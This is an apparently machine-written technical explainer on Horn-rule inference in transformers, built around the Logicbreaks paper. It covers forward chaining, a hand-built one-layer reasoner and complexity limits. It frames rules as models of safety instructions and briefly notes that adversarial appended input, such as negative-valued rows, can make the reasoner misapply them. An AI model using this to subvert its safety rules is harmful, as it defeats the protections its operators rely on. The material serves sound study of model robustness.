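# Can small transformers faithfully execute Horn-clause rules, and how do adversarial prompts mislead them?

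## What is Horn-rule inference, and what counts as executing it faithfully?

Horn-rule inference is a simple form of logical deduction. It starts from statements taken as true and rules of the form "if P and Q, then R", and works out everything that follows from them. The rules are named after the logician Alfred Horn, who pointed out their significance in 1951. Programmers have long used them in expert systems, deductive databases and the programming language Prolog. An ordinary program carries out these deductions quickly and exactly. It is less obvious that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can do the same, because it computes with real numbers and has no separate component for applying rules.

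Companies that deploy language models give them written instructions, many of which amount to if-then rules, such as "if a user asks how to build a bomb, refuse." In *Logicbreaks*, Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025) use Horn rules as a simplified model of such instructions. They prove that a very small transformer can apply the rules exactly, but that a short addition to the input can make it apply them incorrectly. To judge either result, we need an exact definition of correct rule application and some knowledge of how a transformer works.

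### Facts, rules and forward chaining

A proposition, written here as a capital letter, is a statement that is either true or false, such as "I have wool". A fact is a proposition that holds from the start. A Horn rule has the form "if A and B, then C". The condition may join any number of propositions with "and", but it may not contain "not". The conclusion must be a single proposition, so "if C, then E or F" is not a Horn rule. The logic is propositional, meaning it treats each statement as a whole and has no way to write "for every item x".

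The running example comes from Xue and colleagues, who took it from the video game Minecraft, where players craft items out of other items. A stands for "I have a sheep", B for wool, C for string, D for a log, E for a stick and F for a fishing rod. Having an item and being able to make it count as the same thing. With → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", the rules are

A → B,  B → C,  D → E,  C ∧ E → F

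and the facts are A and D. The player has a sheep and a log and wants to know what else is within reach.

Forward chaining applies every rule whose condition holds, adds the conclusions to the known propositions, and repeats until nothing new appears. The proof state is the set of propositions known after a given step.

| Step | Proof state | As a vector | Rules whose condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
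| 0 | {A, D} | 100100 | A → B, D → E |
| 1 | {A, B, D, E} | 110110 | A → B, B → C, D → E |
| 2 | {A, B, C, D, E} | 111110 | all four |
| 3 | {A, B, C, D, E, F} | 111111 | all four |

The rule B → C contributes nothing to the first step, because B enters the state only at the end of it. At step 3 every condition holds, but the state already contains every conclusion, and the process stops. (A reader who consults the paper should know that one figure caption in Xue and colleagues lists A → C in place of B → C. The derivation printed in that figure fits B → C.)

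The table also shows the notation that a neural network can work with. With the propositions in alphabetical order, a proof state becomes a row of six digits, 1 for known and 0 for not known. A rule becomes a pair (α, β), where α marks the propositions in the condition and β those in the conclusion. The rule C ∧ E → F is the pair (001010, 000001). If β contains several 1s, the pair is shorthand for several rules with the same condition. A rule applies to a state s when α ⊆ s, that is, when s has a 1 wherever α has one. For a set of rules Γ, one step of forward chaining is then the function

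Apply[Γ](s) = s ∨ ⋁ { β : (α, β) ∈ Γ and α ⊆ s }

where ∨ means "or", digit by digit. In the first step of the example, two rules apply and the formula gives 100100 ∨ 010000 ∨ 000010 = 110110. Since every application that changes the state adds at least one proposition, forward chaining over n propositions settles after at most n applications.

The same function is defined for deductive databases in Sergot's (2005) Imperial College London lecture notes, *Minimal models and fixpoint semantics for definite logic programs*, so it is not specific to neural networks. The notes also present van Emden and Kowalski's theorem that applying the function repeatedly derives all the propositions that follow logically from the rules and facts, and no others.

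### Three properties of a correct run

A system receives rules and facts and produces a sequence of proof states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, where s₀ is the set of facts. Xue and colleagues call the system correct if its sequence is the one that Apply generates. They split this requirement into three properties to give different failures separate names.

- The sequence is monotone if sₜ ⊆ sₜ₊₁ at every step t. No known proposition drops out.
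- It is maximal if, for every rule (α, β) and every step, α ⊆ sₜ implies β ⊆ sₜ₊₁. Every applicable rule takes effect.
- It is sound if each proposition in sₜ₊₁ either was already in sₜ or belongs to the conclusion of a rule whose condition held in sₜ. Nothing appears without support.

From {A, D} the correct next state is {A, B, D, E}. A system that produces {B, D, E} has dropped A, the sheep, so its sequence is not monotone, though it applied both rules and added nothing unsupported. A system that produces {A, B, D} has skipped D → E, so it is not maximal. One that produces {A, B, D, E, F} has added F, the fishing rod, before deriving the string it requires, so it is not sound. Each error violates only one property, so none of the three follows from the other two. In the paper's example of unsoundness, the state after {A, D} is {F} alone, which violates all three.

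A sequence is monotone, maximal and sound exactly when Apply generated it. If Apply generated the sequence, then by the formula sₜ₊₁ contains sₜ, the conclusion of every applicable rule, and nothing else, so all three properties hold. Conversely, suppose a sequence has the three properties. By soundness, everything in sₜ₊₁ comes from sₜ or from an applicable rule, so sₜ₊₁ ⊆ Apply[Γ](sₜ). By monotonicity, sₜ₊₁ contains sₜ, and by maximality it contains the conclusion β of every applicable rule, so Apply[Γ](sₜ) ⊆ sₜ₊₁. Hence sₜ₊₁ = Apply[Γ](sₜ) at every step, which means Apply generates the whole sequence from its initial facts.

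Any departure from forward chaining therefore breaks at least one of the three properties, whether or not an attacker caused it.

The definition requires more than the right final answer. Suppose each of the three faulty systems above makes its mistake once and then proceeds correctly. From {A, B, D}, the next correct step gives {A, B, C, D, E}, which is what an undisturbed run would contain at that point, so skipping the rule once doesn't change the final answer. To prevent the fishing rod (E) from being derived at all, something has to suppress D → E again at every later step. Adding F too early doesn't change the final answer either, since the rules support F two steps later. Only losing the sheep (A) changes the final set, because no rule concludes A. Checking only final answers would therefore miss two of the three errors.

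When a system writes ordinary text, the strict definition can also reject acceptable answers. Xue and colleagues explain their results on the DebugML blog, where a model answer to the crafting question lists wool, string, stick and fishing rod in that order. Read as a sequence of proof states, this answer is not maximal, because the rule that produces the stick, D → E, applies from the beginning, yet the stick comes third. For language models, they therefore check a simpler condition, whether the output leaves out any derivable item. A missing item implies that the run was not maximal, but a run can include every derivable item and still not be maximal.

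### Extra premises never remove a conclusion

The word "monotone" has a second use in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* explains that in a monotonic logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. The property defined above instead concerns successive states under fixed premises. Sergot distinguishes the two by calling an operator "progressive" if its output always contains its input, and "monotonic" if a larger input never gives a smaller output. An operator that returns only immediate conclusions is monotonic but not progressive. With the single rule "if Q, then P", it turns {Q} into {P} and loses Q. Apply is both, because its formula includes the old state in the new one.

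Horn logic is monotonic, meaning that adding facts or rules never removes a conclusion, because a rule applies whenever α ⊆ s. Suppose that s ⊆ s′ and Γ ⊆ Γ′. Any rule of Γ that applies to s also applies to s′, so Apply[Γ](s) ⊆ Apply[Γ′](s′). By induction, each state of the original run is a subset of the corresponding state of the enlarged run. If the player in the example also starts with wool, the states are {A, B, D}, {A, B, C, D, E} and then all six propositions. The player gets the fishing rod one step earlier, and every proposition derived in the original run is still derived.

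The absence of "not" is essential here. Sergot's smallest counterexample is the rule "P if not Q", where "not Q" means that Q is absent from the state. The rule yields P from the empty state but nothing from {Q}, so adding Q removes a conclusion. Excluding "not" limits which instructions Horn rules can represent. DebugML gives the example of a safety rule that requires the model to refuse questions about bomb-building from anyone who is not an admin. To write this as a Horn rule, one has to treat "the user is not an admin" as a separate proposition and supply it as a fact. No further fact can then withdraw it, not even "the user is an admin". Horn rules therefore cannot represent an instruction that lapses when new information triggers an exception.

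Monotonicity also limits how the attacks can be explained. If the hostile text only added Horn rules and facts, a faithful reasoner would still derive the fishing rod, but it could also derive new conclusions. For example, if someone adds F as a fact, F follows from the enlarged set of premises even if the original rules and facts don't support it. Soundness under attack therefore depends on which premises serve as the standard, and Xue and colleagues use the original ones.

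### Entailment and Horn satisfiability

Much of the literature on the difficulty of this problem states it as Horn satisfiability, which is defined in terms of clauses. A clause is a list of propositions and negated propositions joined by "or". The rule C ∧ E → F is false only when C and E are true and F is false, so it is equivalent to the clause ¬C ∨ ¬E ∨ F, where ¬ means "not". A Horn clause is a clause with at most one proposition that is not negated. Facts such as A and denials such as ¬F are also Horn clauses. Horn satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the propositions makes every clause in a given set of Horn clauses true.

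Rules and facts entail a proposition P if P is true under every assignment that makes them all true. Equivalently, P is entailed exactly when the clauses together with its denial, ¬P, are unsatisfiable. In the running example with ¬F added, A forces B, B forces C, D forces E, C and E force F, and F contradicts ¬F, so no assignment makes every clause true. Without the fact D, the clauses are satisfied when A, B and C are true and D, E and F are false, so a player with a sheep and no log gets no fishing rod. The answer to the satisfiability question is thus the reverse of the answer to the entailment question, which Xue and colleagues leave implicit when they translate entailment into satisfiability. To translate satisfiability into entailment, they introduce a proposition ⊥, for falsehood, and turn each clause whose propositions are all negated into a rule that concludes ⊥, so ¬F becomes F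 → ⊥. The clauses are unsatisfiable exactly when forward chaining derives ⊥.

The restriction to Horn clauses makes inference easy for a conventional computer. Garg explains in *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms* that if two assignments satisfy a set of Horn clauses, so does the assignment that makes true only what both make true. A satisfiable set therefore has a single smallest satisfying assignment, and forward chaining finds it in time proportional to the number of propositions plus the total length of the clauses. Sergot shows that the propositions true in this assignment are exactly the entailed ones. The non-Horn clause A ∨ B, by contrast, has two smallest assignments, one with only A true and one with only B true, and entails neither A nor B. Horn satisfiability is still among the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time (it is P-complete), which is relevant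 to what a network with a fixed number of layers can do in a single pass.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns a sequence of vectors into another sequence of the same length. The vector for each input item is its embedding, and the number of entries in that vector is the embedding dimension d. In a language model, the items are tokens (words or pieces of words), and training determines their embeddings. In the theoretical model of Xue and colleagues, each item is a whole rule or proof state, written in 0s and 1s as above.

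Attention is the operation by which one position draws on the others. The network multiplies each embedding by three matrices of weights to obtain a query, a key and a value. The query at one position, multiplied entry by entry with the key at another and added up, gives a score for that pair. The softmax function converts a position's scores z₁, …, z_N into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

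weight of item i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

The output at that position is the sum of all values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose three items have scores 0, 0 and −4. The exponentials are 1, 1 and about 0.018, so the weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. If the values are 10, 20 and 90, the output is about 15.7. This is close to 15, the average of the first two values, because the third item has little weight. Softmax can approximate "average over the best-scoring items and disregard the rest", but with finite scores it never gives an item a weight of exactly zero.

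Adding a fourth item with score 0 changes the weights to about 0.331, 0.331, 0.006 and 0.331. Each of the first three items loses a third of its weight, although their scores are unchanged. In Horn logic, by contrast, adding a premise leaves every earlier conclusion in place. Whether the lost weight affects the final output depends on how the rest of the network uses the weighted sum.

A set of query, key and value matrices is called an attention head. In most language models attention is causal, meaning that each position draws only on itself and on earlier positions, so the last position is the one that has access to the whole input. A residual connection adds the input of an operation to its output, which lets information pass through even if the operation contributes little. After attention comes a feedforward block, which processes each position separately: it multiplies the vector by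 a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative entries by 0 (a function known as ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix. Xue and colleagues write their one-layer model as

R(X) = ((Id + Ffwd) ∘ (Id + Attn))(X)

where the rows of X are the embeddings, Attn and Ffwd are the attention and feedforward blocks, Id stands for the residual connection, and ∘ means that the right-hand part acts first. Their model has one such layer with one head. GPT-2, a small language model that they also study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

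Standard transformers also use layer normalization, which shifts and rescales each vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before any learned adjustment, it turns (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) into practically the same vector, about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The theoretical model omits layer normalization to keep the construction simple. The omission is harmless when showing that the rules can be applied, but it matters for attacks that rely on very large numbers, because normalization would shrink those numbers.

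A language model generates text autoregressively, which means it computes the next token, appends it to the input and runs again on the longer sequence. When the appended text consists of intermediate reasoning steps, this is called chain of thought. The reasoner of Xue and colleagues does the same with proof states, so one pass through the network corresponds to one use of Apply. Given the four crafting rules and {A, D}, it has to output {A, B, D, E}. That state becomes the new last row of the input, and the next pass has to output {A, B, C, D, E}.

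### Capacity, training and hostile input

Whether a transformer can execute Horn rules faithfully is at least three separate questions, and evidence about one does little to answer the others.

A network has the capacity to execute Horn rules if there are weights with which it reproduces Apply on all rules and facts up to some size. A proof of capacity may set these weights by hand and need not address training. DebugML stresses that the theorem on one-layer transformers is of this type, and that its researchers know of no way to guarantee that a network learns the correct weights.

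Training adjusts weights to reduce the error on examples, but it may not find weights that perform the task. The usual evidence that it has is accuracy on new examples. Xue and colleagues score their trained reasoners strictly, counting a prediction as correct only if all n digits of the state are right at every step. But a high score still mainly reflects the rule sets that the sampling procedure tends to produce, whereas a capacity theorem covers every rule set within its limits, including those that random sampling would almost never generate.

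Robustness requires the output to remain correct whatever an adversary appends to the input, so a robustness claim must specify what the adversary may append. In the theoretical setting of Xue and colleagues, the adversary may append a few rows of any real numbers, including negative ones. Their capacity theorem covers only inputs in which every row encodes a rule or a proof state in 0s and 1s, which excludes rows with negative entries. The proof of correctness is therefore compatible with the attacks on the same weights. A person who types text into a language model can only choose tokens, and Xue and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that some token embeddings can have the same effect as the negative entries.

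## How can a single transformer layer be built to apply Horn rules?

Xue and colleagues write out the weights explicitly. For a given number of propositions n and a maximum input length N_max above 2, their theorem gives one setting of the weights with which the layer reproduces forward chaining for every set of rules and facts, as long as the number of rules plus the number of steps stays below N_max. The network is the one-layer, one-head model introduced above, with embedding dimension d = 2n and 4d hidden units in the feedforward block. In the crafting example, n = 6, so each row has 12 entries and the feedforward block has 48 hidden units.

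The rules are given as input together with the facts rather than stored in the weights, so the same weights have to work for all rules. The layer needs a general procedure for finding the rules whose conditions hold, gathering their conclusions, and adding these to the proof state. In the construction, the attention scores check the conditions, the softmax average gathers the conclusions, and the feedforward block turns the result back into 0s and 1s.

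### One row per rule

Each input row has two halves of n entries, α first and then β. The crafting example starts with five rows.

| Row | First half (α) | Second half (β) |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 100000 | 010000 |
| B → C | 010000 | 001000 |
| D → E | 000100 | 000010 |
| C ∧ E → F | 001010 | 000001 |
| Proof state {A, D} | 000000 | 100100 |

The proof state has the form of a rule with an empty condition. Such a rule always applies, so "if nothing, then A and D" asserts A and D. The layer can therefore treat facts and rules alike, and earlier states can remain in the input because they only assert what is already known.

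The rows carry no information about their position, so reordering the rules doesn't change the result, just as in logic. Only the last row's position matters, because the network's answer comes from there and the outputs at all other rows are discarded. Causal attention, used in the main text of Xue and colleagues, gives the same answer as the unrestricted attention in their proof, because the last row has access to the whole input in both cases.

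### Checking a condition with a score

Let s be the current proof state and **1** the vector of n ones. The entries of s − **1** are 0 for known propositions and −1 for unknown ones. The dot product of this vector with a rule's condition α, (s − **1**)·α, is therefore minus the number of propositions in α that are still unknown. It equals 0 exactly when α ⊆ s, and is −1 or lower otherwise.

The attention head can compute this number because it is a product of something from the last row with something from the rule's row. The query matrix moves the second half of a row into the first half, and a constant query bias subtracts 1 from each entry, so the query at the last row is (s − **1**, **0**). The key matrix keeps the first half of a row and multiplies it by a positive constant λ, so the key of rule j is (λαⱼ, **0**). The score of rule j is then

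zⱼ = λ (s − **1**)·αⱼ

With λ = 6 and s = 100100, the rules A → B and D → E score 0. The state is missing one proposition that B → C requires, so that rule scores −6. It is missing both propositions that C ∧ E → F requires, so that rule scores −12. The state row has an empty condition, so it also scores 0.

The bias is essential here. Without it, the score would be proportional to s·α, the number of conditions that are met. In a state that contains A and C but not E, the rule C ∧ E → F would then score as high as A → B, although only A → B applies. Counting missing conditions gives all applicable rules the same score, however many conditions they have. (Further on, the paper splits this score into parts and prints the bias term without its factor λ. The matrices in the proof itself include the factor, and the construction needs it.)

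The first half of the last row is always zero, so half of the entries in the product of the query and key matrices don't affect that row's scores. Xue and colleagues note that those entries can take any values. So a network could apply the rules correctly with attention matrices that are far less tidy than those in the proof.

### Gathering the conclusions

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. In the first step, three rows score 0 and two score well below 0, so the exponentials are 1, 1, 1, about 0.0025 and about 0.000006. Each row that scores 0 therefore gets a weight of about 0.333, and B → C gets about 0.0008. In general, if m rows score 0, each gets slightly less than 1/m. In theoretical work, average-hard attention is the idealized version of this pattern, with a weight of exactly 1/m on each of the m top-scoring rows and 0 on the others.

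Softmax weights depend only on how the scores compare with one another and always sum to 1, so if the input contained only rules, they would receive the full weight even when none applied. For example, if a player has no items, the rules A → B, B → C and D → E each score −6. Without the state row, these three would share almost all the weight, and the layer would wrongly add wool, string and a stick to the player's items. The state row prevents this error because it always scores 0, so it receives nearly all the weight when no rule applies.

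The value matrix keeps the second half of each row and multiplies it by another positive constant, μ. The residual connection adds the old state. Writing wⱼ for the attention weight of row j, the second half of the last row becomes

x = s + μ Σⱼ wⱼ βⱼ ≈ s + (μ/m) · (sum of β over the m rows that score 0)

plus a small leak from the rows that score below 0. With μ = 8, the first step gives B and E about 2.66 each. That is just under 8/3, because the other two rows take a little of the weight. A and D get about 3.66, of which 1 comes from the residual connection and 2.66 from the state row. C should be absent, but it gets a leak of about 0.007, and F gets about 0.00002.

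Xue and colleagues include the correct factor, μ/m, in their intermediate derivation but omit it in their main text and final proof, where they write this result as s plus the plain sum of the β. Attention with fixed weights can't produce the plain sum, because m changes from one step to the next while μ does not. The theorem still holds, since the next stage only needs each value to lie on the right side of a gap.

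### Rounding back to 0 and 1

The feedforward block, together with its residual connection, has to send every value up to 1/3 to 0 and every value from 2/3 upwards to 1. Between these limits it follows the straight line 3x − 1. Xue and colleagues state that four hidden units per entry suffice but do not print the weights. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of standard constructions that Xue co-wrote, give a general recipe for functions made of straight pieces. Applied to this case, it yields

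x + [ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)] + [3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)]

The first bracket equals −x and cancels the residual connection, which would otherwise add the unrounded value to the answer. The second bracket is the rounding function. For B, with x = 2.66, it gives 3 · 2.33 − 3 · 2.00, which is 1 if all decimals are kept. For C, with x = 0.007, both terms are 0.

Four hidden units for each of the 2n entries give the theorem's width of 8n = 4d. This width isn't minimal, because only the second half of the row needs rounding, while the first half stays at zero. The unit ReLU(−x) could also be removed for inputs made of 0s and 1s, since x is then never negative.

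Most of the layer's weights and biases are zero. For n = 6, 144 of the 1,644 are nonzero. Apart from λ and μ, the nonzero ones are constants such as 1, 3 and −1/3 that don't depend on the input's length.

### The second and third steps

After the first pass, the new state is {A, B, D, E}. It becomes a sixth row, (000000, 110110), and the same layer runs again on all six rows. The query now comes from the new state, so the rule B → C scores 0. The rule C ∧ E → F scores −6 because the state lacks only C. The other five rows, three rules and two states, score 0. After the second pass, the input has seven rows, and all of them score 0.

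| Pass | m | A | B | C | D | E | F | State after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.66 | 2.66 | 0.007 | 3.66 | 2.66 | 0.00002 | {A, B, D, E} |
| 2 | 5 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 1.60 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 0.004 | {A, B, C, D, E} |
| 3 | 7 | 4.43 | 4.43 | 3.29 | 4.43 | 4.43 | 1.14 | {A, B, C, D, E, F} |

In the second pass, B gets 1 from the residual connection, 1.60 from the rule A → B and 1.60 from the newer state row. C gets 1.60 from the rule B → C alone. In the third pass, the fishing rod, F, gets 8/7, or about 1.14, from its only rule. The three states match those that Apply produces.

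A fourth pass returns the full state again. The layer has no stop signal, so whoever runs it must either fix the number of steps in advance or check whether the state has stopped changing.

The values for newly derived propositions fall from 2.66 to 1.60 to 1.14 because each pass adds at least one row that scores 0 (the latest state), which reduces the share of the other rows. With μ fixed, the value for a new conclusion would eventually fall below 2/3, so the theorem needs a limit on input length.

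### Why a sum can replace "or"

Apply joins the conclusions with "or". The network has no such operation across rows, because attention can only form weighted sums. A feedforward block can compute "or" exactly by taking the maximum of its inputs, but it processes one row at a time, so it has no access to the other rules.

The sum of a set of 0s and 1s is enough to recover their "or". If no applicable row has a 1 for a proposition, the sum is 0. If one row does, the sum is 1, and further rows only raise it, so a threshold between 0 and 1 tells the two cases apart. In the second pass, two rows and the residual connection all add to B, giving it a value of 4.20, while C has 1.60. The threshold turns both into 1. For the same reason, repeated rules and old states don't cause errors.

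The argument depends on no term being negative. A negative term can cancel positive ones in a sum, as in 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, whereas an "or" with a 1 among its inputs stays 1 whatever else is added. This cancellation can't happen within the theorem, where every entry is 0 or 1, but the attacks on the hand-built reasoner use it.

### How large μ and λ have to be

Correctness now reduces to the three properties of a correct run. For a given pass, let N be the number of input rows.

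- *Monotone.* A known proposition gets 1 from the residual connection, and everything added to it is zero or positive. Its value is at least 1, so it rounds to 1.
- *Maximal.* A proposition that an applicable rule concludes gets at least μ times that rule's attention weight. The weight is close to 1/m, so the requirement is roughly μ/m ≥ 2/3, or μ ≥ 2m/3. To cover the small loss to the other rows, note that a top-scoring row can never have less than the average weight 1/N. Hence μ = 2N/3 always suffices.
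- *Sound.* An unsupported proposition gets weight only from rows that score −λ or lower. There are at most N − 1 of these. Each has an exponential of at most e^(−λ), and the softmax denominator is at least 1 because of the state row. The leak is therefore at most μ(N − 1)e^(−λ), and it stays below 1/3 if λ ≥ ln(3μ(N − 1)).

Because only the run that Apply generates has all three properties, these conditions prove the theorem for each pass. Rounding then returns a state of 0s and 1s, so the same argument applies to the next pass. Values of μ and λ chosen for the longest input also work for every shorter one.

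The example shows what goes wrong when either constant is too small. With μ = 4, the fishing rod would get only 4/7, or 0.57, in the third pass, and the feedforward block would output 0.71, which is neither 0 nor 1. With λ = 1 and μ = 8, the leak to C in the first pass would be 0.84, which the feedforward block would round to 1, so the player would have string before having any wool.

Substituting μ = 2N/3 into the condition on λ gives λ ≥ ln(2N(N − 1)), so λ = 2 ln N + 0.7 is enough. For the example's longest input, N = 7, μ is about 4.7 and λ is about 4.6. For 1,000 rows, μ is about 667 and λ about 14.5; for a million rows, λ is about 28. With these thresholds, λ cannot grow more slowly, because if N − 1 rules all conclude the same proposition and each lacks exactly one condition, the leak comes close to the bound and λ must be about 2 ln N.

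Xue and colleagues require much more, choosing both λ and μ to be Ω(N_max), which means they grow at least in proportion to the maximum length. This is right for μ but more than their own error estimate requires for λ. They bound the leak by a multiple of μ³e^(−λ), which a λ of about 3 ln N would already keep small. The two lower bounds are also insufficient by themselves, because they allow μ to be enormous while λ is only proportional to N_max, and then the leak is no longer small. One has to fix μ first and choose λ to match it. Suitable weights still exist, but the attention scores need only moderate gaps, and μ is the constant that has to grow with the prompt.

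The factor 2 in 2 ln N arises because the rule-applying head has to scale up its average, which a simple lookup does not require. In a lookup, a head retrieves a single value of 0 or 1 from one of N positions. Yang and colleagues show that a score gap of ln(8N) keeps the error at or below 1/4, which a feedforward block can round away. The rule-applying head has to detect one conclusion among as many as N equally weighted rows, so it multiplies the average by a μ proportional to N. This also multiplies the leak, so the gap needs another ln N.

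Logarithmic scaling of attention scores also appears in work on long inputs. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) find that the critical scaling factor in a simplified model is log n for n tokens. Below it, all tokens collapse towards one direction, and above it, each token effectively attends only to itself. The Horn construction has a similar lower limit but no upper one, because applicable rows tie at exactly 0 and multiplying by a larger λ cannot break the tie. The power of the logarithm depends on the score pattern, and *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) leaves it as a parameter. Here it is 1 because the number of missing conditions is a whole number, which keeps every inapplicable rule at least one unit below the applicable ones before scaling.

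The gap is fixed for Horn rules in this encoding, but not necessarily for other transformers. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) proves that every transformer with average-hard attention has some positive gap at each input length, since there are only finitely many inputs of that length. That gap may shrink as inputs grow, and the scaling factor then has to compensate for that too.

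### What "exact" means here

Xue and colleagues call their reasoner "theoretically exact", referring to the proof states the layer outputs. The attention weights inside the layer are only approximate, as the leak of 0.007 shows. Rounding removes these errors completely at every pass, so a run of 50 steps is as accurate as a run of one, provided the input stays within the length limit. The proof uses real numbers, but a computer with limited precision adds small errors. These matter more when μ is large, because the rounding function subtracts two numbers that can be about three times as large as μ to get 1.

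The construction also needs to omit layer normalization to be exact. It compares values with fixed constants, namely the −1 in the query bias and the thresholds 1/3 and 2/3. Normalization would shift the values relative to these constants by an amount that varies by row. Yang and colleagues describe a partial remedy, storing every number with its negative so that the mean is always zero. Normalization then only rescales each row, but the scale still varies, so the weights above would need further changes. Xue and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that omitting normalization gives their model no additional power, but their proof does not supply weights for a layer that includes it.

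The construction's largest assumption is that the rules are already encoded as pairs (α, β). A language model instead receives a sentence such as "If I have Wool, then I can create String" as a series of tokens. Before a construction like this could run, earlier layers would have to recognize the two items, work out which is the condition, and collect both in one vector. The construction omits these steps, and its single layer has no spare capacity for them.

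Xue and colleagues support this assumption with linear classifiers trained to read the final proof state from GPT-2's embedding of the last token, after the model had finished writing out its reasoning. They used between 32 and 256 propositions and trained a separate classifier for each of the 12 layers. The classifiers did better on deeper layers and worse with more propositions. These results support the idea that a language model's embeddings contain the proof state in a form close to a list of 0s and 1s. They are weaker support for the rest of the encoding, because the classifiers did not test whether the model represents each rule as a pair of such lists or whether its attention heads count missing conditions.

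## How many steps, and how long a prompt, does the correctness proof cover?

The hand-built reasoner is correct for derivations of any depth, as long as the number of rules plus steps stays below N_max. Beyond that limit, some prompts made only of valid rows make the layer give wrong answers. The theorem covers only rules about fixed propositions, so it excludes rules that use "for all".

Each step requires a full pass through the network and adds a row to the input, so it would be better to find every conclusion in a single pass. There are strong reasons to believe that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for every set of Horn rules.

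### Why one pass is not enough

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by a polynomial in the input length. A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and a very simple procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. Horn satisfiability is P-complete because every polynomial-time computation corresponds to a circuit of logic gates, and Horn rules can describe such a circuit. Each wire u gets two propositions, u₁ for "u carries 1" and u₀ for "u carries 0". An "and" gate with inputs u and v and output w becomes three rules:

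u₁ ∧ v₁ → w₁,  u₀ → w₀,  v₀ → w₀

A "not" gate becomes the rules u₁ → w₀ and u₀ → w₁. With the input bits as facts, forward chaining derives the value on every wire, one level of gates per step.

TC0 is a much smaller class. It contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with polynomially many threshold gates, which output 1 if at least (or at most) k of their inputs are 1. Longer inputs may need more gates, but the longest path from input to output stays the same length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that such circuits can simulate any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and computes with O(log n) bits of precision on n input tokens. The architecture processes all positions in parallel, but this design fixes the length of its chain of dependent operations.

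If such a transformer could decide every Horn satisfiability problem in one pass, Horn satisfiability would be in TC0. TC0 circuits can also translate every problem in P into Horn satisfiability, so TC0 would equal P. Most complexity theorists think the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it. The impossibility result therefore depends on the assumption that TC0 ≠ P.

The difficulty comes from the number of steps rather than the work in each step. To compute Apply once, a circuit needs one level of gates to check which rules' conditions hold and another to check, for each proposition, whether an applicable rule concludes it, so a few levels are enough for any number of rules. Running Apply T times takes a circuit about T times as deep, and if TC0 ≠ P, no redesign can always reduce that depth to a constant.

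The bound is asymptotic, so a fixed network may still solve every instance up to some size. It also covers only exact solutions. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) starts from this bound to study how well networks of different depths approximate those solutions. Finally, the bound depends on limited precision, since earlier work showed that transformers with infinite precision can simulate any computer program.

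*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that fixed-depth transformers stay within TC0 even if their width grows polynomially with the input, as long as the weights are easy to compute. So the hand-built reasoner is not exempt from the bound just because its embeddings have 2n entries and grow with the number of propositions.

### What written-out steps add

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* states explicitly that the bound does not apply to a transformer that reads its own earlier output. Each pass still has a fixed depth, but it starts from the result of the previous pass, so t passes form a chain of computation about t times as long as one pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much computational power this adds for different numbers of intermediate steps. The table includes a later improvement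 for a logarithmic number of steps.

| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | All regular languages (patterns that a machine with finite memory can recognize), and nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P, including Horn satisfiability |

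A few written-out steps therefore add almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper placed transformers with logarithmically many steps in a slightly larger class, L, and their 2025 paper tightened this to TC0. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds the same divide across the literature, with essentially all known results placing transformers inside TC0 without chain of thought and beyond it with chain of thought.

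The positive results in the table use idealized transformers. Their attention is average-hard, a position cannot attend to itself, and layer normalization can act on selected parts of a vector. The hand-built reasoner uses ordinary softmax attention, but it writes a whole proof state at each step, whereas the transformers in these theorems write one token from a fixed vocabulary. A language model would need several tokens to record each new proposition. This makes little difference, because a run over n propositions can add at most n.

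With r rules, forward chaining can change the state in at most r steps, far fewer than the last row of the table might suggest. Once a rule has applied, its conclusions stay in the state, so applying it again adds nothing. Each step that changes the state must therefore use at least one rule that did not apply before. The theorem for the whole of P needs polynomially many steps because translating another problem into Horn rules can make the input much longer.

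### One layer per inference step

A network can also perform inference steps in successive layers, without writing anything out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, construct weights of this kind for BERT, an earlier language model in which every position has access to the whole input. Their theorem says that a BERT with L layers can solve every problem in their test domain that requires at most L − 2 steps. The first layer parses the text, the last one produces the answer, and each layer in between performs one step. BERT-base has 12 layers, and the constructed version solved all problems of depth 10 or less. (The main text of Zhang and colleagues gives layers 2 to 10 and the last layer one step each, which leaves one of the 12 layers without a role. The appendix has ten reasoning layers and agrees with the theorem.)

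The problems are written in a fixed English template, with up to 30 propositions, up to 120 rules and no more than three conditions per rule. After parsing, a single vector holds the name and truth value of each condition in a rule and of its conclusion. Three attention heads, one for each condition, match the condition to conclusions with the same name and copy their truth values, with priority given to those marked true. The feedforward block then marks the rule's conclusion as true if all its conditions are true.

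This nearly reverses the division of work in Xue and colleagues' design, where the attention scores check the conditions and the feedforward block detects whether any rule has contributed a conclusion.

| | One layer, repeated | One layer per step |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | L |
| Inference steps | Fewer than N_max minus the number of rules | At most L − 2 |
| Cost of another step | Another pass and another row | Another layer |
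| Input | Rules already encoded as 0s and 1s | English sentences in a fixed template |
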